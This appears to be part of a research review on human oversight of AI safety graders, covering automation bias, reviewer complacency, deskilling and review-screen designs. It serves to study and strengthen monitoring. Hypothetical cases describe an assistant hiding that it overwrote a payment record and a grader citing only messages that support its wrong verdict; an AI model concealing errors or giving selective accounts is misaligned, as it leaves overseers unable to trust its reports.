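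A simple example shows how this inflates the score. Suppose GPT-4 gives a certain tag to 20 excerpts, and people who haven't seen its suggestions give the tag to ten, five of which GPT-4 also tagged. Measured against the human labels, a quarter of GPT-4's tags are right and it has found half of the excerpts people tagged, which gives an F1 score of 0.33. Now suppose people see GPT-4's suggestions and accept ten more of them. They have now tagged 20 excerpts, 15 of which match GPT-4's. Its score rises to 0.75 because the human labels have changed, even though its own tags are the same as before.

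Something similar happened with the real tags. GPT-4's score for recognising discussion of health education rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Unaided people applied the tag for basing vaccine decisions on data to four excerpts, while people who had seen suggestions as text applied it to 19. A researcher using the second set of labels would have reached a different conclusion about what mattered to the community. For a safety team, the same effect would change how common a type of misconduct seems to be.

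Measuring agreement between annotators, which researchers often treat as a sign of reliable labels, would not have revealed the problem. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted those tags in advance. The annotators also reported more confidence in their work and a better understanding of the task, which would normally seem like good signs too.

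Llama 3.1's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the researchers used labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

### What carries over to professional reviewers

The four studies measured different things, so their results are not directly comparable in size:

| Study | Participants | AI systems | How often the AI was wrong | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 416 crowd workers | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | 35% to 37% | Correction rate fell by 14 to 16 points |
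| Jain and colleagues | Crowd workers, from about 72 to 475 per condition | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12% overall, about 40% on low-confidence sentences | Full analysis reduced accuracy where the AI was wrong |
| Recchia and colleagues | 106 freelancers | GPT-4 | 25% | Confidence in wrong answers rose after research |
| Schroeder and colleagues | 410 crowd workers | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 | No agreed right answer | GPT-4's measured score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 |

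All four studies found that seeing an AI's conclusion makes people more likely to agree with it, even when it is wrong. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if all four were independent, because Rishub Jain led both the DeepMind study and the one by Shi and colleagues, which borrowed some ideas from the DeepMind study. The other two studies come from separate groups and used different tasks.

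Unlike these participants, professional reviewers know the scoring criteria, have read many transcripts, and can ask the test's designers what it was meant to show, all of which should help them. Recchia and colleagues accept that expert judges might show less confirmation bias than theirs did. But evidence from radiology suggests that experience reduces deference without removing it, and the practised fact-checkers still lost accuracy when they saw the AI's full analysis.

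The AI's error rate also matters. Shi and colleagues chose questions that AI systems often get wrong and excluded datasets on which models were nearly perfect. Their participants faced a wrong AI answer on about one question in three. A reviewer whose grader is right 97 times in 100 sees far fewer mistakes and has less reason to expect one, so the correction rates in these studies may be higher than a safety team would achieve on routine findings.

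The age of the models could push in the same direction. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are old, and stronger models have since replaced even the two that Shi and colleagues tested. A better model should make fewer mistakes, but it may defend the remaining ones more convincingly. None of the four studies compared weaker and stronger versions of the same assistant, so this is a guess.

The inflated accuracy score is the safest result to generalize to other reviewers. If reviewers accept wrong suggestions that they would otherwise have rejected, their labels will overstate the AI's accuracy, whether they are crowd workers or senior researchers, though the size of the effect depends on who they are.

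It is also plausible that professionals would correct fewer errors after reading a grader's verdict and reasons. Two of the studies found this effect, using different tasks and models. Warnings and bonuses did not prevent it in the one study that tried them. The exact figures, such as the fall from 36.7% to 20.6%, are a poor guide to what would happen in a safety team.

The finding about online research probably applies best to reviewers working outside their own field, such as a machine-learning researcher deciding whether a grader was right to clear a conversation about virology. It may not apply to a reviewer who can recognise the decisive message on sight.

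The benefit of showing evidence alone is the least certain to carry over to safety review. It disappeared among practised raters. The DeepMind raters could also check a claim against the whole web, but a safety reviewer who sees only the messages a grader cites is reading what the grader chose, even if there is no verdict to copy. In the invented invoice case, the grader cited two real messages but left out the one that showed it was wrong.

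## Does human review get worse over time?

The experiments on checking AI output lasted an hour or, at most, a few weeks. A safety reviewer may check the same grader's verdicts for years, which is long enough for both complacency (checking too little after a good run) and deskilling (losing the ability to check, or never gaining it) to develop. The best records of people checking less come from software, where many reviewers have judged AI-written code. The evidence on lost skill comes mostly from medicine and from experiments on learning.

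### Seven months of reviewing AI-written code

On GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain code, a proposed change to a project is called a *pull request*. A reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or only comment, and can attach *inline comments* to particular lines. Approving a pull request is like signing off on a safety finding, because other people then rely on what the reviewer approved.

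*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used these records to test whether reviewers become more lenient as they gain experience with AI agents. The study covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI Codex. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early part of each person's record to 36.8% in the late part. Individual approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for the rest.

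Yu and colleagues also divided the reviews into ten groups by how experienced the reviewer was at the time:

| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, people commented without deciding. The 14.5-point rise in this table is larger than the 6.7-point rise between early and late reviews, partly because it compares the two extreme groups. If the researchers ranked reviews by a simple count, the last group would also contain only the busiest reviewers, who may differ from the others. The 6.7-point figure is safer because it compares each reviewer's early and late reviews.

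The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time is presumably waiting, so the figure does not measure how long reviewers spent reading.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. The first is rational trust, in which the reviewers learned that the agents write good code and reasonably became more willing to approve it. The second is workload, in which a growing backlog delays reviews and eventually pushes people towards approval. The third is *habituation*, in which people inspect less after repeated good experiences, almost automatically.

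The researchers favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation because the reviewers who began approving more also tended to comment less (the correlation between the two changes was −0.556). Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review than before, while those whose rate was stable wrote about as many.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Reviewers often write inline comments to explain what needs fixing, so a reviewer who finds fewer problems will write fewer comments even if they still read every line. Yu and colleagues also assume that a reviewer with well-founded trust would keep inspecting as deeply as before, but expecting fewer mistakes is a good reason to inspect less deeply.

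Easier work or more lenient reviewing overall would not explain the data well. The pull requests did not get smaller, and reviewers approved a smaller share of human ones over time. In January, reviewers in these projects approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of human ones. By June, the human rate had fallen to 29.1%, and the agents' rate was about ten percentage points higher than that.

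Improvements in the agents' code would produce the same pattern, and the agents were updated during 2025. Two other results count somewhat against this explanation. Reviewers who worked with several agents increased their approval of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. And when the researchers modelled each person's approvals using both experience and calendar date, approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers but with the date for only 46%. If improving code were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. But the two effects are hard to separate, because each reviewer's experience grows as time passes and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer.

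Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, such as a count of the bugs that reviewers let through, so their study shows that reviewers' behaviour changed but not that the change did harm. If the share of approved code with serious bugs stayed level as approvals rose, that would favour rational trust as the explanation, while a rising share would favour habituation.

### Fewer catches as the prompts pile up

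A planted error avoids that problem because the right answer is known. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs code, and in its manual mode it asks the user's permission before it acts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured.

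Human reviewers caught dangerous commands 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and people caught six of the 116 it missed.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits habituation well, but it could also partly reflect who was still being tested, since people who click through prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt more often than careful people do. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier, so it had an interest in making manual approval look bad. Still, the decline happened within a single session, and a safety reviewer with several hundred verdicts to check in an afternoon could reach the fiftieth in the first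 hour.

Older research on automation suggests the same. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. People caught fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. A later review by Parasuraman and Riley lists reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation. An AI grader that performs steadily for months therefore creates the conditions in which people monitored less well, although a few hours in a simulator is only a rough guide to a year of reviewing.

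### Why people miss rare problems

People may also miss more problems because there are few to find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people who search images for a target miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. This *rare-target effect* can occur without an automated aid, an earlier run of good advice or any loss of skill. It matters in safety review because wrong clearances are very rare. In the worked example with 10,000 transcripts, ten of the 9,613 clearances were wrong.

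A standard model of detection shows how this can happen to someone who reads every transcript with the same care. Suppose each transcript gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. For clean transcripts the level averages 0, for violations it averages 2, and in both cases it varies with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. If d is the distance between the two averages and p is the share of transcripts with a violation, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes overall is

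threshold = d/2 + (1/d) × ln((1 − p)/p)

With d = 2, the results are:

| Share with a violation | Best threshold | Violations missed | Clean transcripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally perceptive in all three rows. When violations are rare, a slightly odd transcript probably contains no violation, so a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible needs much stronger evidence before objecting. In the last row, the reviewer is right more than 99% of the time but misses nine violations in ten.

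That is a poor policy if a missed violation does more harm than a false alarm. When a miss does 99 times as much harm, the best threshold in the last row returns to 1.0, and the reviewer misses only 16% of violations but also objects to 16% of clean transcripts. A team that treats these false alarms as wasted time will push its reviewers back towards the higher threshold without anyone deciding to accept more misses.

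Real reviewers do not calculate thresholds, and searching a picture differs from following an argument over thirty messages. But the model shows that a reviewer's catch rate can fall without the reviewer becoming careless or less able. It also undermines a common way of estimating performance, because a reviewer who catches 84% of violations in a training set where half the transcripts contain one may catch far fewer in a real audit.

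### How much checking is sensible?

If a grader improves, its reviewers should probably spend less time on each verdict. Judging whether a reviewer is complacent therefore requires knowing how much checking the grader's true error rate warrants. Lijo (2026) gives a simple model of this in *Counting the Bandages*.

Suppose an AI draft is wrong with probability q, and that finding an error takes κ minutes on average. The chance of still having missed it shrinks exponentially as the checking goes on. Repairing an error costs R minutes, and letting one through costs c minutes of somebody's work later. A person who wants to minimise the total should check for

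V = κ × ln(q / q†) minutes, where q† = κ / (c − R).

If q is below q†, checking is not worth the time it takes. In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is about 0.85%. When the AI is wrong on 10% of drafts, the person should check each one for about 12 minutes. When it is wrong on 1%, they should check each for less than one minute. About 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after review in both cases, because the person has used the AI's improvement to save time. Checking time can therefore fall sharply without any loss of quality.

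More errors get through when the person underestimates the error rate. Someone who believes it is 1% when it is really 10% also checks for less than a minute, but about 8.5% of their drafts still contain an error after the check, ten times as many as for someone who knows the true rate.

The hypothetical reviewer from the office-assistant audit, who still trusted the grader after its error rate had tripled, had a milder version of this problem. If κ has Lijo's value and the error rate is high enough to justify some checking, they would check each finding for about five and a half minutes less than they should and let through three times as many errors as they should. This could happen even if the reviewer had not grown lazy, because their belief about the grader was reasonable until the grader changed.

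About 0.1% of the clearances in the worked example were wrong. If checking a clearance for a violation takes five minutes on average, the model implies that checking is worthwhile only if catching a violation is worth more than about 80 hours of work. Many safety failures would be worth far more than that to prevent, so checking could still be right. But the reviewer bears only the time spent checking, because the harm from a missed violation falls on users or another team.

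A long run of accepted verdicts also justifies less trust than one might think. Lijo calculates that someone would need to audit 352 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. Verdicts accepted without a full check don't count toward that total. A reviewer who fully checks eight transcripts in each packet would need 44 packets to reach 352, and would have to start again when the grader or the tested model changed.

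Lijo tested part of the model using AI reviewers instead of people. Copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. They could look up one line at a time, and their instructions gave the cost of a lookup and of an error that reached the client. When they knew the briefs' true error rate, most of them checked either everything or nothing, and they switched between the two near the error rate at which a full check became worth its cost.

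In the key comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. Reviewers who knew this let no errors through. Of the 40 reviewers whose instructions gave the rate as 3%, 29 looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Every reviewer who looked up a line that exposed an error corrected the error, so the false belief did harm by making reviewers check less, not by changing how they judged what they saw. An added instruction to treat claims like the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. Of the 40 reviewers who received it, 26 described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

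An AI model doing the arithmetic in its instructions doesn't prove anything about how people behave. People rarely know a grader's error rate or how much harm a miss would do, and they may keep checking out of conscience or stop out of boredom. Still, the pattern matches Skitka's suggestion that people follow a wrong directive mainly because they fail to look at other evidence. It also gives a team reason to worry about what its reviewers have heard about the grader, since a figure from last year's validation could affect how much they read today.

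### Users who approve more and interrupt more

People can approve fewer of an AI agent's actions by hand and still supervise it closely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. At 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

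Anthropic interprets this as a shift from a tedious kind of checking to a more useful one. New users approve each step in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company's internal figures are also encouraging. Between August and December 2025, staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

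A higher interruption rate does not necessarily mean that users are better at detecting errors. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, in which the agent needs more guidance. Because the product asks for approval by default, some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people who wanted it from the start but took a while to change the setting. The comparison is also between newer and longer-term users, and those who found the agent unreliable may have left before their 750th session.

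The August article about permission prompts is more pessimistic about the same product. Users approved 97% of the prompts, which Anthropic took as a sign that many were clicking by reflex. Yet they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The two rates are not directly comparable, because plans give people more to disagree with, but they suggest that people who approve prompts passively can still review plans actively.

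Both accounts could be right. People may learn that approving hundreds of small steps is pointless, do it badly, and then switch to watching for trouble. Whether that is safe depends on whether trouble is visible. A programmer sees a failed test or a program that will not start, and Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise for this reason. In safety review, the equivalent of an interruption would be to open a transcript that the grader had cleared. Low scores don't prompt a reviewer to do that, so a reviewer who gives up routine reading may have no other check to replace it.

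### Can reviewers lose a skill they once had?

In the cases so far, the reviewer could have caught the error by looking properly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argues that automation can also take away people's ability to catch errors. She was writing about chemical plants and similar industries, where computers had taken over normal running and people stayed on to watch them and deal with emergencies.

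Bainbridge argues that operators' skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time watching a computer may no longer be one. A skilled operator moves the process smoothly to its new level with a few well-judged adjustments, while an unpractised one overcorrects. People also retrieve knowledge quickly only if they use it often. But the computer hands over control when something unusual has happened, which is when the operator needs more skill than average. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators so rarely have to act.

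She also notes that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly step in has no such feel. Similarly, a safety reviewer who opens one transcript out of 400 may not know how the model usually reports its work, and so can't tell that one cheerful message is unusual.

Bainbridge also doubted that requiring operators to write down readings would keep them attentive, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The same could be true of a reviewer who copies the grader's score onto a form and ticks a box.

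The paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and much of it concerns physical control. Reading transcripts is a mental skill, which might last longer than a physical one. The best-known evidence that AI erodes an expert skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can now mark possible growths on the screen during the exam.

Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors did without the software, in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. They measured the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%).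 The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjustment for other factors.

A drop that large would matter to patients, but the study was not randomised. Sánchez notes that the patients may have differed between the two periods, the season had changed, and detection may already have been falling. It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise a growth. Their centres were still using the software for other patients, so they may have become used to having help and looked less carefully when it was off. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and they might have recovered quickly if their centres had stopped using the software.

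In a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after its removal. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before | With software | After removal |
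|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline, so the trial found no lasting gain or deskilling.

The trial was prospective and larger, but it also had weaknesses. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so other changes over the years could have hidden an effect. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Individual results also varied a good deal. One experienced doctor's result fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%.

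The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The odds ratio for finding something after exposure, compared with before, was 0.69 in Poland (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 for the experienced Norwegians (0.76 to 1.12). The intervals overlap, so a modest decline would be compatible with both. Both results could also be right if doctors do worse without the software only while they are used to having it available, but neither study was designed to test that. So far, the evidence that experts lose a skill after some months of AI assistance is limited and mixed.

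### Can new reviewers fail to learn it?

Bainbridge noticed a second danger, which may be worse than losing skills. The people who monitored the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and she reports a concern that those plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. Unlike someone who has lost a skill, a person who never had it has no earlier performance to compare with, so they and their manager may not know that anything is missing.

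Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help stops people from learning new skills. They had 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, complete two tasks with Trio, a library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

On a 27-point scale, the programmers with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower than those without it. The paper reports a 17% gap, and Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, although 4.15 points is about 15% of 27. The group with AI was not significantly faster. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill most like a safety reviewer's. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI ran into more errors while working and learned by fixing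 them.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted nearly everyone in the AI group into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% |
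| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check the code | 4 | 24% |

Participants chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups were also tiny. The results are therefore weak evidence that people can keep learning if they ask the right questions.

The main result also covers only early learning of one library, not professional skill built up over years, because the quiz came straight after a task of at most 35 minutes. Participants earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to study. Programmers who used Trio every day at work would have many more chances to learn it.

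Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether AI harms learning. The overview *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) contrasts Shen and Tamkin's result with a supervised trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes. In that trial, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. The overview also cites trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help improved immediate performance but reduced later performance without AI, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

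In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. People's results with AI also overstated what they could do afterwards without it, so a team that judges its reviewers only by their assisted work may overestimate how well they can review alone.

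Evidence from medicine is more hopeful. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with detection software did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study had only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. But it is plausible that the software helps trainees learn, because they still look at the bowel and see each mark beside the tissue it refers to. They would have no occasion to look if an AI did the task for them.

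### A reviewer who reads summaries for a year

No study described here followed people who review AI safety findings over time, so what follows is an inference from other kinds of work.

Suppose a reviewer who read hundreds of full transcripts in an earlier job now receives one audit packet a week. At first they open a few transcripts from each packet. After some months they read only the AI-written summaries, because the summaries have always seemed to match the transcripts. A new colleague who joins at that point learns the job from summaries.

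Reviewers will probably check less as they gain experience, which is the best-supported part of the prediction. The pull-request records, the dangerous commands and the older monitoring experiments all suggest this, though only some of them show that people missed more as a result. Checking less might be the right response for a while, but reviewers would be unlikely to notice when it no longer was.

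Suppose the reviewer had kept reading two randomly chosen cleared transcripts from every packet, or about 100 a year. With the grader from the worked example, the chance that at least one of these was wrongly cleared is about 10%. If the grader's misses tripled, the chance would rise to about 27%. So the reviewer would most likely find no wrong clearances in either case, and would find none by reading only summaries.

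The experienced reviewer might also lose the skill, but this is much less certain. The Norwegian doctors kept theirs after using the software, but they went on examining patients throughout. A reviewer who reads only summaries stops doing the task altogether, which is closer to the situation of Bainbridge's plant operators. Such a reviewer would still notice when totals don't add up or a conclusion is stronger than its evidence, but would get no practice at spotting the one message in thirty that contradicts the rest. Even a skill that is preserved could go out of date, because a newer model's mistakes may be hidden in ways the reviewer has never seen.

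The new colleague is the greater worry. They are more like the programmers who had the AI write all their code than the trainees who saw software marks on a live image. Good summaries could teach them something, especially if they open the messages that a summary cites and ask why those matter. The raters in the DeepMind study got better at fact-checking with practice, but they were judging each sentence themselves. Someone who only reads conclusions doesn't get that practice. The World Economic Forum article *The oversight paradox* makes the same point with a thought experiment about a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing any.

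For a time, the team might see no difference between the experienced reviewer and the new one. Both would sign the same packets, agree with the grader about equally often and take about as long. The difference would appear when someone gave them a raw transcript and asked what was wrong with it. As long as the experienced reviewer is there to answer, the team may not learn that the new one can't identify the problem.

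The problem could also spread beyond individual reviewers. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of international research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. If experienced staff design the graders, write the criteria and settle disputed cases, the process depends on their knowledge of raw transcripts. Their successors would inherit the criteria and have to decide when they no longer fit, without having read the transcripts that informed them.

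## What should a reviewer see, and in what order?

In the DeepMind experiments, warnings and bonuses did not stop people from following a wrong AI analysis, so a safety team has more reason to change the review screen than to write another reminder. The team can decide whether the grader's verdict appears before the transcript, after it or not at all, and how much work a reviewer must do to disagree with the verdict.

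### Judging before seeing the verdict

In a *judge-first review*, the reviewer reads the transcript, records a score and a reason, and only then sees the grader's score. The best-known test of this idea is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca and colleagues showed online workers pictures of meals. The workers had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. The analysis covered 199 people. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some screens showed the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three *cognitive forcing functions*, design features that make people think before they accept advice. People had to answer first and could then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

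| When the AI's suggestion was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think recovered just under half of the accuracy they lost when suggestions were wrong. Across all questions, with right and wrong suggestions combined, it made no difference (57% against 56%). The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports making people think first, but it doesn't show that having them answer first works better than the other two designs.

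Buçinca and colleagues split participants by how much they enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs helped both halves find the ingredient, but only the half who enjoy demanding thought got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the replacement. That half also trusted the forcing designs less than the simple ones and was less keen to use them again, while the other half showed no such dislike. Across all participants, the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. A team that lets its reviewers vote on the review screen may well end up with the less safe one.

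*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of order more directly. In the study, 150 people read witness statements and rated a defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the third of three cases, a supposed AI system gave the opposite verdict to the one the statements supported. Among participants who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. In the other two cases, the AI was right and seeing its assessment first helped. Of the participants who saw it first, 63% got both cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged before seeing it.

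Most of the gain disappeared once the judge-first group saw the wrong verdict and had to confirm or modify it. Only 43% then gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group. Of the 74 people in the judge-first group, 32 were still right and only 10 adopted the AI's verdict outright. The other 32 ended up on "medium", seemingly as a compromise between the evidence and the AI's verdict.

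In a judge-first review, the software should lock the reviewer's first score before it reveals the grader's, and store any change as a second entry with a reason. If it keeps only the final score, the team loses the reviewer's independent judgement.

Other work supports the concern about order. *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports that expert annotators chose the same labels as an AI 43.9% of the time when they worked without its suggestions and 71.5% of the time when they saw them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, people's estimates moved towards the AI's whether or not it was accurate, and this effect was stronger under time pressure. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews swayed people most when the summaries came first and when they were negative, and much less if people had already read the reviews.

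The main drawback is that someone has to read the whole transcript every time. The procedure also fails if reviewers enter the first score without reading. Since nearly all transcripts are clean, a reviewer who does this and enters a 2 will nearly always match the grader. Asking for the number of the message that decided the score makes it harder to skip the reading, though not impossible.

### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

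A stricter procedure never shows the reviewer the grader's verdict, so the verdict cannot influence the reviewer's score. The software passes on the transcript, perhaps with the relevant messages marked, and removes the grader's score, reasoning and confidence. Someone else, or a script, compares the two scores afterwards. In the DeepMind study, quoted evidence alone helped beginners but not practised raters.

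Reviewers may still be able to infer the grader's verdict after the team deletes the verdict field. In the office-assistant audit, the packet held the 20 highest-scoring transcripts and five random ones, so a reviewer who knows this can guess that any given transcript has a high score. The marked messages can also reveal the verdict if the grader marks only those that support it, as it did with the deleted invoice. It would be safer to mark the same kinds of message in every transcript, such as every message in which the model changed a file or reported to the user. The team would also have to mix flagged and cleared transcripts in proportions that reviewers don't know.

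Hiding the grader's verdict also means that a reviewer who overlooks an edited log gets no hint if the grader detected it. Hiding the verdict therefore makes sense only if someone examines the cases where the reviewer and the grader disagree, which may be most of the work.

### Writing the criteria first

People can also make their judgments earlier, before there is any AI output to rely on. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a post from the University of New Hampshire, recommends that experts list the pieces of information that matter for each request, and that an AI then look for those pieces in large volumes of output. The post agrees that having people grade before they see the AI's score removes anchoring. But it argues that they must still use a complex rubric to reduce a long response to a single number, and that two people will read the rubric differently or overlook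 different things.

For the payment-record scenario, an expert would write down what an honest assistant would have to tell the user: that it overwrote the record, and that the current version is an older copy. The grader would then report which message contains each item, or that none does. A reviewer can check this more easily than a score of 2, because they can see which items have no message listed.

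*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI-assisted social science. In its workflow, the lead researcher makes decisions before any estimates are visible, so that a welcome result cannot influence the method. The paper did not measure how long people spent on these decisions or what they looked at, so it supports the workflow as a whole more than any claim about human attention. The New Hampshire post also doesn't report a test of whether reviewers with such a list catch more wrong AI verdicts.

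One known difficulty is *criteria drift*, which the post attributes to work by Shankar and colleagues (2024). People refine their criteria as they grade, and some criteria occur to them only after they see particular outputs. A list written entirely in advance will miss unexpected behaviour, which is often what an audit is meant to find. The team could read a small batch of transcripts without scores, write the list, freeze it for the main run, and keep a field for "something else is wrong here". Writing lists for 100 scenarios takes expert time, but the team can reuse them when it tests the next model.

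### Arguments for both conclusions

The screen can show the best case that the model hid its mistake and the best case that it did not, instead of one verdict with reasons. The two cases appear in random order, and the reviewer isn't told which one matches the grader's verdict. The evidence for this design is weak. In the DeepMind study, showing two opposing analyses neither helped nor harmed, and in the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who read both arguments did about as well as the model alone. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing alternatives might make annotators' labels less uniform, but they did not test this.

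Reviewers have twice as much argument to read, and both arguments can leave out the same message from the transcript. If 99 transcripts in 100 are clean, putting a well-written case for concealment beside each one will also make many of the clean ones look suspicious. The method seems better suited to the few transcripts on which a person and the grader already disagree, where either side could plausibly be right.

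### Making claims cheap to check

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people notice an AI's mistakes, using three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their joint results with the AI. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites a more hopeful finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

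Both findings make sense if people compare the effort of checking a claim with the effort of trusting it. A paragraph arguing that the assistant was honest takes time to check, and it sounds convincing before anyone has checked it. A reviewer can check a claim like "In message 9, the assistant told the user about the deletion" in seconds. So a grader should break the reason for its verdict into small factual claims and link each one to the exact transcript line that supports it.

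Links to the transcript help reviewers catch only some errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 crowdworkers checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, with the original table on the same screen. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that didn't meet one of the definitions printed on the screen. By analogy, reviewers with links should catch a grader that misquotes a transcript much more often than one that quotes it correctly but misjudges what the quotation means.

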